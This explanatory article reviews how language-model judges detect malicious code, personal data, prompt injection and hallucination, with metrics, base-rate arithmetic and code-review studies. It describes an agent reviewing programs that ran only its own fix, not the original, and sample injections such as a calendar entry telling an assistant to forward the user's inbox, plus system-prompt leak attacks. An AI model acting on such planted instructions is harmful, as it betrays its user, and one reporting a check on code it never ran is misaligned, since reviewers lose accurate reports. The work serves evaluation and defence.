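# Why language-model judges handle code and personal-data checks better than prompt injection and hallucination

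## What a security judge decides and how its errors are counted

A language-model judge is a language model with instructions to make a particular decision about a text. Security teams use judges when there is too much text for people to read, such as the answers of a chatbot under test, the emails and web pages that an AI agent opens, or the code that a programming assistant writes. The judge usually gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the text contains malicious code, personal data, an invented fact, or a prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give.

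*LLM as a Judge*, an article by Burton, Shala and Das that the security company Trend Micro published in August 2025, reported that some models do well on code and personal data but often struggle with prompt injection and hallucination. It gave no figures by task. Testing that contrast requires knowing what each judge decided and how researchers counted its mistakes. Both vary from study to study, even when the studies use the same terms.

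### From text to verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is what the judge evaluates, C is the context that comes with it (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples), and R is the result. X can be two answers to compare or a longer list to rank. In security work, X is usually one item, and R is one of two labels, often with a short reason.

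*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) prints its prompts in full, which shows what C looks like in practice. The basic prompt starts with an instruction to decide whether an AI assistant's response promotes or explains harmful behaviour. It then gives the two permitted labels and the condition for each, the output format, and finally the question and response between marker tags. A longer version adds five rules, including one that good intentions do not excuse a harmful answer. The longest adds worked examples. In every version, the model must return a small machine-readable JSON object with an explanation of at most 50 words and a verdict.

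Biskupski and Kleber tried 37 models and five prompts. GPT-4o scored best with the longest prompt, while most of the smaller models did better with a shorter one. Identifying a judge therefore requires naming both the model and the prompt.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used a much shorter prompt. The model receives the user's request and one tool output (whatever a program returns to an AI agent, such as a file or search results) and must answer Yes if the output contains an attempt to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. Liu used the probability the model gave to "Yes" relative to "No" as a score between 0 and 1, rather than the answer itself. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn this score into a verdict.

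Some decisions need more than the text and the criteria. Burton and colleagues used a known attack to make a Llama model print its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, and gave the output to GPT-4o to judge. GPT-4o recognised the leak only after they supplied the true system prompt for comparison. They attributed the earlier failure to the missing reference, which is plausible, but the first attempt also reused a judge prompt written for malicious code, so the criteria changed when the reference was added.

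Then a program has to find the verdict in the model's output. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets, several models answered "somewhat_similar" where the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar", and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material at all. The text being judged can also keep the judge from giving a verdict. When Burton and colleagues passed an encoded role-play attack to a Llama-based judge, it repeated the attack or played along instead.

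Researchers score these non-answers differently. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, followed the default of the monitor they tested and counted each one as a flag. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 174 times, and excluding those refusals lowers its false-alarm rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) counts non-answers as errors. One model in that study caught only 7 of 377 injected tools, but 75 of the study's 503 tools did not fit into its context window and another 65 of its outputs did not parse. Those cases cannot explain most of its misses, but they mean that its detection score also reflects formatting problems.

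### The four tasks

Malicious code is the simplest of the four to judge. For example, a crafted prompt may lead a chatbot to write a reverse shell, which the judge should flag. A reverse shell is a script that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands the attacker sends.

Personal data, or PII (personally identifiable information), is information tied to a person, such as a name, identity number or health detail. "Order 4471, Maria Keller's insulin pump, shipped on Monday" contains PII, while "Order 4471 shipped on Monday" does not.

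A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in data such as an email or a web page. Suppose a user asks an assistant for tomorrow's appointments, and a stranger has written one of the calendar entries. Its description contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. The judge has to flag that entry and allow harmless ones, such as a dentist appointment.

Hallucination covers two different errors. A contextual hallucination is a statement that the source text does not support, such as a summary that puts a meeting on Tuesday when the original email has it on Thursday. A judge with both texts can compare them. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world. For example, Burton and colleagues got the model deepseek-r1 to recommend installing "mlj" as a Python package. MLJ is a machine-learning framework for Julia, a different programming language, but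 a judge could not tell that from the answer alone.

Dataset names do not always match these distinctions. Biskupski and Kleber's 50-item malicious-code dataset also includes phishing text. Their truthfulness dataset provides reference answers, so a judge can do well by comparing an answer with the reference, without knowing the fact.

### Questions that look alike

In the calendar example, a filter that reads the entry before the assistant does should flag it as containing an attack. If the assistant then ignores the planted instruction and lists the appointments, a judge that reads the reply to decide whether the attack succeeded should return "no".

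Burton and colleagues asked their judge whether an attack had succeeded. They sent crafted prompts to a target model, passed its responses to the judge, and had people label whether each attack had worked. Liu's judge screens incoming data for attacks. A result on one task is weak evidence about the other, and the Trend Micro remark about prompt injection should be read with that in mind.

Abbasi and colleagues worked with recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle email, banking and travel while exposed to planted text meant to misdirect them. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the runs where the attack succeeded, in 94.7% of the runs where it failed, and in no harmless run. A text search for those phrases would therefore detect attacks almost perfectly but give almost no indication of whether they had succeeded.

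They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that never sees the planted text. It looks at the agent's actions and decides whether the latest one serves a goal the user did not set. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 21% of the failed ones. Flagging a failed attack is an error if the monitor is supposed to detect only successful attacks, but not if it is supposed to detect any attempt.

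With code, it is similarly easy to confuse three questions: whether a program is malicious, whether it meets its specification, and whether it is vulnerable. A login form that pastes the user's input straight into a database query can meet its specification and still let an intruder read the whole database. It is vulnerable but not malicious. A reverse shell written for an authorised security test meets its specification, yet most filters should block it. A sorting function that drops the last item fails its specification but is neither malicious nor vulnerable.

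*CyberSecEval 3* (2024), a benchmark of cybersecurity risks in language models, treats suggesting insecure code and executing malicious code as separate risks. Its test for insecure code focuses on obviously bad practice, not subtle bugs that depend on complex program logic. Burton and colleagues say models are good at evaluating code, but the task they describe is judging whether code is malicious, and their article does not show that a judge can find a subtle vulnerability.

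### Counting errors

Scoring a judge requires ground-truth labels, the answers taken as correct. These can come from people, from tests, or from how the researchers built the data. Biskupski and Kleber relied on a single annotator. Liu planted the attacks himself and labelled a tool output as injected if it differed from the same output in a clean run. At first he had searched each output for the planted text, but the benchmark's software had re-wrapped the lines of one attack, so the search missed it and every output carrying that attack was labelled "benign". If a judge had correctly flagged those outputs, each flag would have been counted as a false alarm.

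If the labels are correct, every item falls into one of four groups: real cases the judge flags, real cases it misses, harmless items it flags (false alarms) and harmless items it passes. The measures are calculated from these counts.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags. Some papers call it the true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags.
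- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

Kappa can measure how well a judge agrees with the labels or with another judge. Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is correct, because both can make the same mistakes. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, for example, AlignmentCheck running on Llama and AlignmentCheck running on Claude agreed with a kappa of 0.69, which doesn't measure the accuracy of either. Consistency across repeated runs doesn't show correctness either. Biskupski and Kleber repeated their tests five times and found at least 95.5% agreement between runs for every judge, right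 or wrong.

In code review, "false positive" is ambiguous because some papers treat a correct program as the positive case and others treat a faulty program as the positive case. The terms "false rejection" (rejecting a correct program) and "false acceptance" (accepting a faulty one) avoid this ambiguity.

### Why balanced test sets flatter a judge

Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one kind of item, so the mix of the test set does not affect them. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all screened items that are real cases. Abbasi and colleagues give the relation, with π for prevalence:

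precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

One of Liu's judges caught 57% of the injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. The figures below apply those two rates to 10,000 items, first when half are attacks and then when 1% are.

| | Half are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks / harmless items | 5,000 / 5,000 | 100 / 9,900 |
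| Attacks caught | 2,850 | 57 |
| Attacks missed | 2,150 | 43 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 98% | 37% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 78% | 98.6% |

Both columns describe the same judge. Almost all of its alarms are real on the balanced set, but nearly two in three are false in the other column. Accuracy is higher in that other column, which is misleading because a judge that never flagged anything would score 99% there.

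Lowering the threshold catches more injections but adds far more false alarms. At its default setting, Liu's judge caught 77.5% of the injections but flagged 6.7% of the harmless outputs. In the right-hand column, that is about 20 more attacks caught and about 560 more false alarms.

Published test sets are much closer to the left-hand column. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. When they recalculated AlignmentCheck's results for a 2% attack rate, precision on AgentDojo was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On a second benchmark, AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of the harmless runs and its precision fell to 5.4%.

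That last result also shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that the judge's false-positive rate will be the same in use as in the test. This assumption may not hold, because the rate can depend on which harmless items the judge sees. A simple statistical detector in the same study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the "hard" ones, which the benchmark includes as difficult negatives. A precision figure should therefore come with a description of the harmless items used to calculate it.

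The same arithmetic applies to hallucination checks. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that look for invented citations, puts GPT-5.1's precision at 4.0% if 2% of citations are invented, so about 24 of every 25 flagged citations would be real. That precision implies that the model flagged invented citations at only about twice the rate of real ones.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion URLs on the open web and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. At that rate, the judge in the table would raise about 1,800 false alarms for every injection it caught. The web rate doesn't apply to inboxes, because an attacker can pick the victim and send the email directly, and a crawl of public pages cannot measure how often that happens. For most deployments, it is better to compute precision for several plausible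 rates.

False alarms also add up within a single task. An agent may read dozens of tool outputs, and in Liu's setting any flag makes the task fail, because the system either drops the output or stops to ask a person. If each harmless output has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 20 outputs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 50 outputs it is 39%.

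Real errors are not quite independent, since a judge that wrongly flags an output format once will probably do so again, but the estimate is still close. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the Qwen-based judge flagged 4.4% of harmless outputs at its default threshold. Tasks there have only 2.3 outputs on average, so independent errors would interrupt about 10% of tasks, and Liu measured 9.0%.

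## Studies that compare the tasks side by side

Giving one judge all four tasks and publishing a score for each would test Trend Micro's contrast directly. The closest studies either combine the tasks into a single score or report separate scores for only some of them. Their results provide mixed evidence for the contrast.

### The cases behind the contrast

Burton and colleagues describe several cases in detail. In the simplest, the judge recognises a reverse shell as malicious. Everything the judge needs is in the code and in the description of malicious code in its prompt.

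GPT-4, used as the judge, did not flag the invented Python package "mlj", although its prompt described package hallucination. It also missed other invented packages for Python and Go. The researchers had expected this because the judge's training data is months old and may cover some programming languages poorly. They switched to looking up each package name in the official registries.

GPT-4o missed the leaked system prompt but caught it when given the original for comparison. Burton and colleagues prefer a model to plain string matching for this task because the leaked text can be worded differently from the original.

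These cases suggest that a judge does well when it is given the necessary information, which differs slightly from the contrast in the article's closing remarks. Leak detection started working although it remained the same kind of task. None of the detailed cases involves personal data or a judge screening incoming text for injections.

### What a pooled score hides

For their benchmark, Burton and colleagues collected over 800 attack strings and responses covering several risk categories from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. Human labellers and several models judged the same items, and the researchers ranked the models by accuracy and F1. Most models scored about the same. They chose Primus-Labor-70B, Trend Micro's own model, which had extra training on about 10 billion tokens of security text and performed almost as well as much larger models at a relatively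 low cost.

Both rankings combine all the categories. The article contrasts the tasks in only one sentence near the end, so readers can't tell how large the gap was, which models showed it or how many items it was based on. Trend Micro also sells products that guard AI applications, and the article recommends them as a remedy for what judges miss. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now far behind the best. The remark may still be right, but it is only as strong as a practitioner's impression.

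In a March 2026 study, Biskupski and Kleber scored judges on eight datasets with 534 items in total. One dataset covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

| Dataset | Items | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 113 | Whether a response could lead to physical or mental harm |
| Illegal activity | 86 | Whether it promotes or explains illegal behaviour |
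| Brand harm | 75 | Whether it could damage a brand's reputation |
| Truthfulness | 68 | Whether it is correct according to a reference answer |
| Personal information | 58 | Whether it contains personal or sensitive information |
| Malicious code and phishing | 50 | Whether it gives instructions for either |
| Similarity | 50 | Whether two short statements mean the same thing |
| Jailbreak attacks | 34 | Whether a jailbreak succeeded |

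The study excluded seven of the 37 models because they could not reliably produce the required output format, and it excluded more after a trial on about 30 items per dataset. It also excluded OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked their inputs, so it provides no evidence of how well they judge. The study tested the remaining twelve models and three prompts on the full datasets, where GPT-4o had the highest F1, 0.96.

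That score is an average over the datasets, weighted by the number of usable outputs from each. Jailbreaks make up only 6% of the items, so a judge with an F1 of 0.50 on jailbreaks and 0.99 on everything else would still average 0.96. A judge that scored 0.70 on malicious code and 0.99 on everything else would also average 0.96. The pooled score therefore can't show whether Trend Micro's contrast or the opposite pattern holds.

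The weighting adds to the problem because, with the longest prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74–85% of their jailbreak verdicts correctly. A dataset on which they made more formatting errors therefore counted for even less in their averages.

The datasets would also limit what separate scores could show. In the jailbreak set, the judge gets the plain question and its answer along with the disguised version, and classifies whether the attack worked, not whether a text contains an injection. The personal data is probably tidier than real records, since it came from GPT-4o and Faker, a software library that generates fake names and addresses. One person provided all the labels, which are roughly balanced in each dataset.

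A pooled ranking can also mislead a team that wants a judge for one task. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool from RAND, an American research organisation. The tool edits responses and checks whether the judge still gives the correct verdict. Some edits should not change the verdict, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content. Others change the correct verdict from "yes" to "no".

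The RAND team tested four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to harmful requests, Persuade contains student essays that the judge scores from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of agents given harmful tasks. No judge was reliable on all four. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on FORTRESS, with 63% of its verdicts correct on average, and first on the essays, with 53%. On HarmBench, the judges did worse with edits to layout than with paraphrases, but on FORTRESS they did worse with paraphrases.

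The samples are very small, with ten original items for each benchmark except AgentHarm, which has sixteen. One item can move a score by ten percentage points, so the exact ranking of the judges means little. The finding that no judge did well on every benchmark is more reliable.

### Specialised judges and second opinions

Burton and colleagues also trained their own judge by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 3.1, on over 1,000 responses that people had labelled. On a fresh, balanced test set, its accuracy was similar to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A model of this size is cheap to run, so a security team with a stable list of attacks could save a good deal of money with a judge like this.

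The saving depends on the list of criteria staying the same. Biskupski and Kleber tested new criteria on five models that other developers had fine-tuned as judges or safety filters. On average, all five did worse than Qwen2.5 7B with a basic prompt, though Qwen is an ordinary chat model of similar or smaller size. The two versions of ShieldGemma, Google's safety filter, did about as well as random guessing. IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was built to handle. Prometheus 2, which was designed for custom criteria, beat Qwen only on personal information.

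Biskupski and Kleber also had each judge check its own work. They called the model a second time, gave it the original task and its first answer, and asked it to find and correct any errors in the reasoning or the verdict.

Nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse, and the few gains were minimal. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 of F1, while the two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, dropped the most. The longer task also caused more formatting failures in Qwen2.5 7B, especially on the jailbreak and truthfulness items, which already contain more text than the others. Since the reviewer was the same model with no new information, the experiment does not show whether a different model, or one with access to outside data, would do better.

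Dev and colleagues combined different models to judge the agent transcripts. Their best group of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same accuracy that GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each had alone.

### The same model on different tasks

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for four screening jobs and reported each one separately. The model screened outside content for indirect injections, user messages for direct injections and jailbreaks, replies for leaked system prompts, and replies for sensitive personal information.

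The researchers began with a plain prompt of a few lines for each kind of threat. An automatic optimiser then wrote 20 alternatives from training examples. The researchers tested the prompts on separate data, kept only those whose miss rate was below 30% with 90% confidence, and chose the one with the fewest false alarms. The table gives the results on a final test set.

| Task | Recall, plain prompt | False-positive rate, plain prompt | Recall, tuned prompt | False-positive rate, tuned prompt |
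|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 62% | 7% | 83% | 14% |
| Direct injection | 65% | 3% | 85% | 0% |
| System-prompt leak | 83% | 62% | 79% | 22% |
| Personal information | 48% | 0% | 85% | 3% |

With the plain prompt, the judge missed more than half of the personal-data cases. This was the lowest recall of the four tasks and the opposite of what Trend Micro reported. A mismatch in definitions probably explains it. The judge's instructions were to block replies that disclose a real person's phone number, address or similar details, and to allow harmful advice that discloses none. The labels came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and any reply in its "privacy violation" category counted as a personal-data case. Advice on how to find a stranger's home address could easily fall into that category, but the prompt allowed it. After the optimiser was given examples of what the labels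 covered, recall rose to 85% with few false alarms.

The leak results complicate the lesson from Trend Micro's case. This judge always had the confidential system prompt to compare against, yet with the plain judging prompt it still flagged 62% of the harmless replies. Tuning reduced that to 22%. A second tuning method reached 92% recall but flagged 40% of the harmless replies. Having the original is evidently not enough to prevent false alarms, perhaps because an assistant that follows its instructions often produces text that resembles them.

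After tuning, recall was about the same for personal data and both kinds of injection, but the judge raised false alarms on 14% of harmless items when checking for indirect injections and on 3% when checking for personal data. This supports Trend Micro's contrast only weakly, because the harmless items also differed. Those in the personal-data set were replies that annotators had marked as safe in every respect, so the set probably contained few borderline cases. In the injection set, the judge was given only the outside content, not the user's request.

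These results also rest on small samples. The test set for leaks had only 40 harmless replies, and the one for direct injections had 77 harmless messages. Even with no false alarms in those 77 messages, the actual false-alarm rate could be about 4%.

Jawad and colleagues also ran the injection tests with an older model, gpt-4o-mini. With the plain prompt, it missed 60% of the indirect injections, compared with 38% for gpt-5.4-mini. It missed slightly fewer of the direct injections, 29% against 35%, but with 55 attacks that is a difference of about three. Newer models do not improve at every task at the same rate, so a difference between tasks found in 2025 may not hold for the models of late 2026.

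OpenAI's documentation for its guardrail software gives ROC AUC figures for the same models on both prompt injection and hallucination. ROC AUC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* reports a test in which models checked 300 statements about companies, half of them hallucinated, against a knowledge source. GPT-5 scored 0.854, and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 0.934. When GPT-5's threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the hallucinations, its precision was 73%, which means it also flagged about 29% of the supported statements. The models had a source to check against, so missing information is unlikely to explain all of the errors.

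OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* tested GPT-5 on 1,000 agent records, half of them positive. GPT-5 scored 0.9997 and caught 99.8% of the positive records at a false-positive rate of 1%. By comparison, one of Liu's judges caught 57% of the injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs at the same false-positive rate.

Part of that gap may come from the models, but the two tests also measure different things. OpenAI used synthetic records, and its judge looks for actions that do not fit the user's request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also retrieves the user's bank accounts. The judge can flag this without recognising an injection. An attack that added a stranger to the meeting invitation would be much harder to spot, because the user's request already involves sending an invitation.

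OpenAI's figures show that Trend Micro's grouping of injection and hallucination as the difficult tasks depends on which injections and hallucinations the judge has to find. They do not show that injection is easier to detect than hallucination in general.

### Different questions about the same text

In all of these comparisons, the texts change along with the task, so the difficulty of the material can't be separated from the difficulty of the question. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking four questions about each of 200 logs of coding agents at work. Three people answered the questions, and their majority answer decided each one. Three models then answered the same questions, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate.

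| Question about the log | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the files it needed and no others? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Did it change its software environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Did it fail to do what the user asked? | 72.0% | 0.37 |

These are not among the four security tasks, but a judge faces the same kinds of question when it monitors an agent for signs of an attack. For the file question, the judge had a list of files and could look for each one in the log. To decide whether the agent had done its job, the judge had to follow every action and work out whether the combined result met the request. Do and colleagues give this as the reason agreement was lower on that question.

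They also count the environment and resource questions among the successes. The raw agreement seems to support this, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was not above zero for either question. Violations of these two kinds were rare, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people most of the time. For environment violations, agreement of 92.5% on 200 logs means 15 disagreements. With that few disagreements, kappa would have been above zero if the judge and the human majority had both flagged even one of the same logs, which implies that they never did. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for wasted resources.

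The choice of model mattered even for the file question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each agreed with people 85% of the time, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01, barely different from chance. Do and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs.

A test with more violations better shows how many a judge would miss. For AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues edited 16 agent transcripts to violate the grading criteria and another 16 to meet them. People reviewed the edits and had to correct most of the violating transcripts. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two violations and raised one false alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations and raised one false alarm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and raised four. Opus and Gemini were both 81% accurate, but Opus would let more violations through and Gemini would interrupt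 more harmless work.

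## Judging code: conformance to a specification and security flaws

Judging whether an ordinary program meets its specification, or whether an attacker could abuse it, is harder than recognising a reverse shell. Current models make few mistakes when checking short functions against their specifications, and many mistakes in earlier counts came from wrong labels. Models that only read the code do much worse at finding vulnerabilities.

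### Conformance to a specification

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met written requirements. The functions came from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and each correct function had a faulty counterpart. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest told the model to explain any rejection and then fix the code.

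The judges generally became stricter when asked for more than a verdict. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. The number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to none. The other models mostly became stricter too, but by less. On HumanEval, Mistral Small became more lenient when asked for an explanation but no fix, rejecting slightly fewer correct programs and accepting more than twice as many faulty ones.

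Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the failure. In 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o sometimes argued that a program was correct but still rejected it.

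They explain the pattern by arguing that asking the model for a fix pushes it to find something to fix. That explanation fits, but the error rates depend on accurate labels, and some of the programs labelled correct were incorrect.

### The replication and its labels

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag first ran every program against the strongest public tests available.

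The MBPP tests in the original study's released code had never run. Each one defined three checks inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 distinct tasks, so eight defective programs labeled "correct" counted 46 times. In 28 cases, the "faulty" program differed from an apparently correct one only in its indentation, which the judge was prompted to ignore. In HumanEval, 17 of the 164 reference solutions failed the stronger tests.

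Farrag removed the programs with doubtful labels, which left 424 correct and 612 faulty ones, including Java translations of HumanEval. The judges rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix.

Farrag then examined the audited "correct" programs that the judges had rejected, running counterexamples and comparing the results with the written requirements. Many of the rejections were right, and this work, together with related checks, exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The benchmark would record a judge's correct rejection of this program as a false rejection.

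| Judges and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows both use the original labels, so wrong labels can't explain the drop between them. The models, their settings and the system prompt all changed between the studies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. With the longest prompt, most of the newer models' apparent false rejections disappeared once the labels were corrected, even though the last two rows include Java programs, which the judges rejected more often than the Python originals.

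The last row may be slightly too low. Farrag concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected, so defects in programs that every judge accepted could have gone unnoticed. The figures also depend on how strictly "correct" is defined. The rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as very large integers, are counted as correct.

About 1% of faulty programs were accepted with either prompt. If ten of every 100 programs are faulty, both prompts catch 9.9 of them on average, but the verdict-only prompt also rejects 3.3 correct programs and the longer one rejects 5.3. The longer prompt also produces about nine fixes that pass the available tests. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect. The longer prompt is a reasonable choice if someone will use the fixes, but it adds almost nothing to an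 automatic gate that uses only the verdict.

Individual models varied widely around the average. On the audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct programs with the short prompt, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Model size probably matters too. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, while the smaller Haiku from the same release rejected 18.6%.

All of these programs are short and self-contained. Farrag cites another 2026 benchmark, RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Judges that rarely reject correct short Python functions may therefore reject correct code of other kinds more often.

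The wording of the prompt can also change a verdict even when it gives the judge no extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the cues around them, such as an appeal to authority or an irrelevant distraction. Accuracy rose when the cues favoured the right answer and fell when they favoured the wrong one. The largest swing for a GPT-based judge was on generated tests, where a distraction cut accuracy from 77% to 63%.

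### What running the code adds

Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and added the results to the longest prompt, which should help if judges reject correct programs because they wrongly predict failures. False rejection fell by only 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. The drop on the adjudicated labels was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A likely reason is that many objections were about inputs the examples did not cover, such as negative arguments, text with accented characters or arrays with repeated values. A program can pass every printed example and still fail on these.

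Jin and Chen used execution differently. In their fix-guided filter, the judge's own fix serves as a test of its verdict. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates. There are four possible results:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter reverses the rejection.
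- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also reverses the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter returns to the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

On average across the five original models, the filter cut false rejection from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Farrag found a smaller effect on the audited Python programs, where false rejection fell from 12.5% to 8.6% while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

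The filter had less to correct this time, and many of the rejections it kept were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on a generated input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of those cases and the original program's output in two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no known defect.

The filter also worked about as well with the requirement's public examples as with the benchmark's hidden tests, which is useful because a real reviewer has no hidden tests. But tests that don't run are worse than weak ones. When MBPP's checks were never called, the filter turned 19 correct rejections into acceptances, compared with 11 when the checks ran.

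A judge that can run code may still run the wrong code. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs with permission to execute Python. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18%. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Even if the fix works, running it can't show that the original program was broken.

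### Vulnerabilities and the paired test

Researchers often test whether a judge can recognise a vulnerability by pairing a vulnerable function with its patched version. The two may differ by a single line. A patched version of the login form described earlier would pass the user's input separately from the query, so the database could not run it as a command. Both versions would still handle passwords and query the same table, so a judge that reacts to risky-looking code would give them the same answer.

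Each pair has four possible outcomes: the judge labels both versions correctly, flags both, passes both, or gets them the wrong way round. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and, on a balanced set, an F1 of 0.67, but it gets no pairs right. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right.

The outcomes also explain the ordinary error rates. A pair with both versions flagged adds one correct flag and one false alarm, so it raises recall and the false-positive rate equally. Subtracting one rate from the other removes these pairs and leaves

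recall − false-positive rate = share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed

A judge therefore can't improve this difference by becoming more suspicious of everything.

PrimeVul is a collection of such pairs from real C and C++ projects. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) cite an earlier result in which GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right. They ran their own tests with three open-weight models from 2026 on 435 pairs. VulTriage, a published system that gives the model descriptions of known weaknesses and facts about the program's data flow, reached 54–59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It also flagged 46–76% of the harmless functions, depending on the model. A second system, VulAgent, reached 52–55% accuracy.

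Lbath and Amini's alternative, REVA, runs the function through the model and uses a small trained classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations instead of asking for a verdict. This reached 59–60%, or 60.7% with two models combined. When one of the same models answered yes or no to the same prompt, its accuracy on the validation set was no better than chance. Lbath and Amini conclude that the model's activations carry information missing from its verdict. That is plausible, but the probe had also learned from thousands of labelled functions, and the model answering directly had not. The probe still flagged about 40% of the harmless functions.

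These were not the strongest models available. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in May 2026, along with one of their own. Each model judged the same 150 functions in C, Java and Python, and a flag counted as a detection only if it also named the right type of weakness.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
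|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 10% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% |
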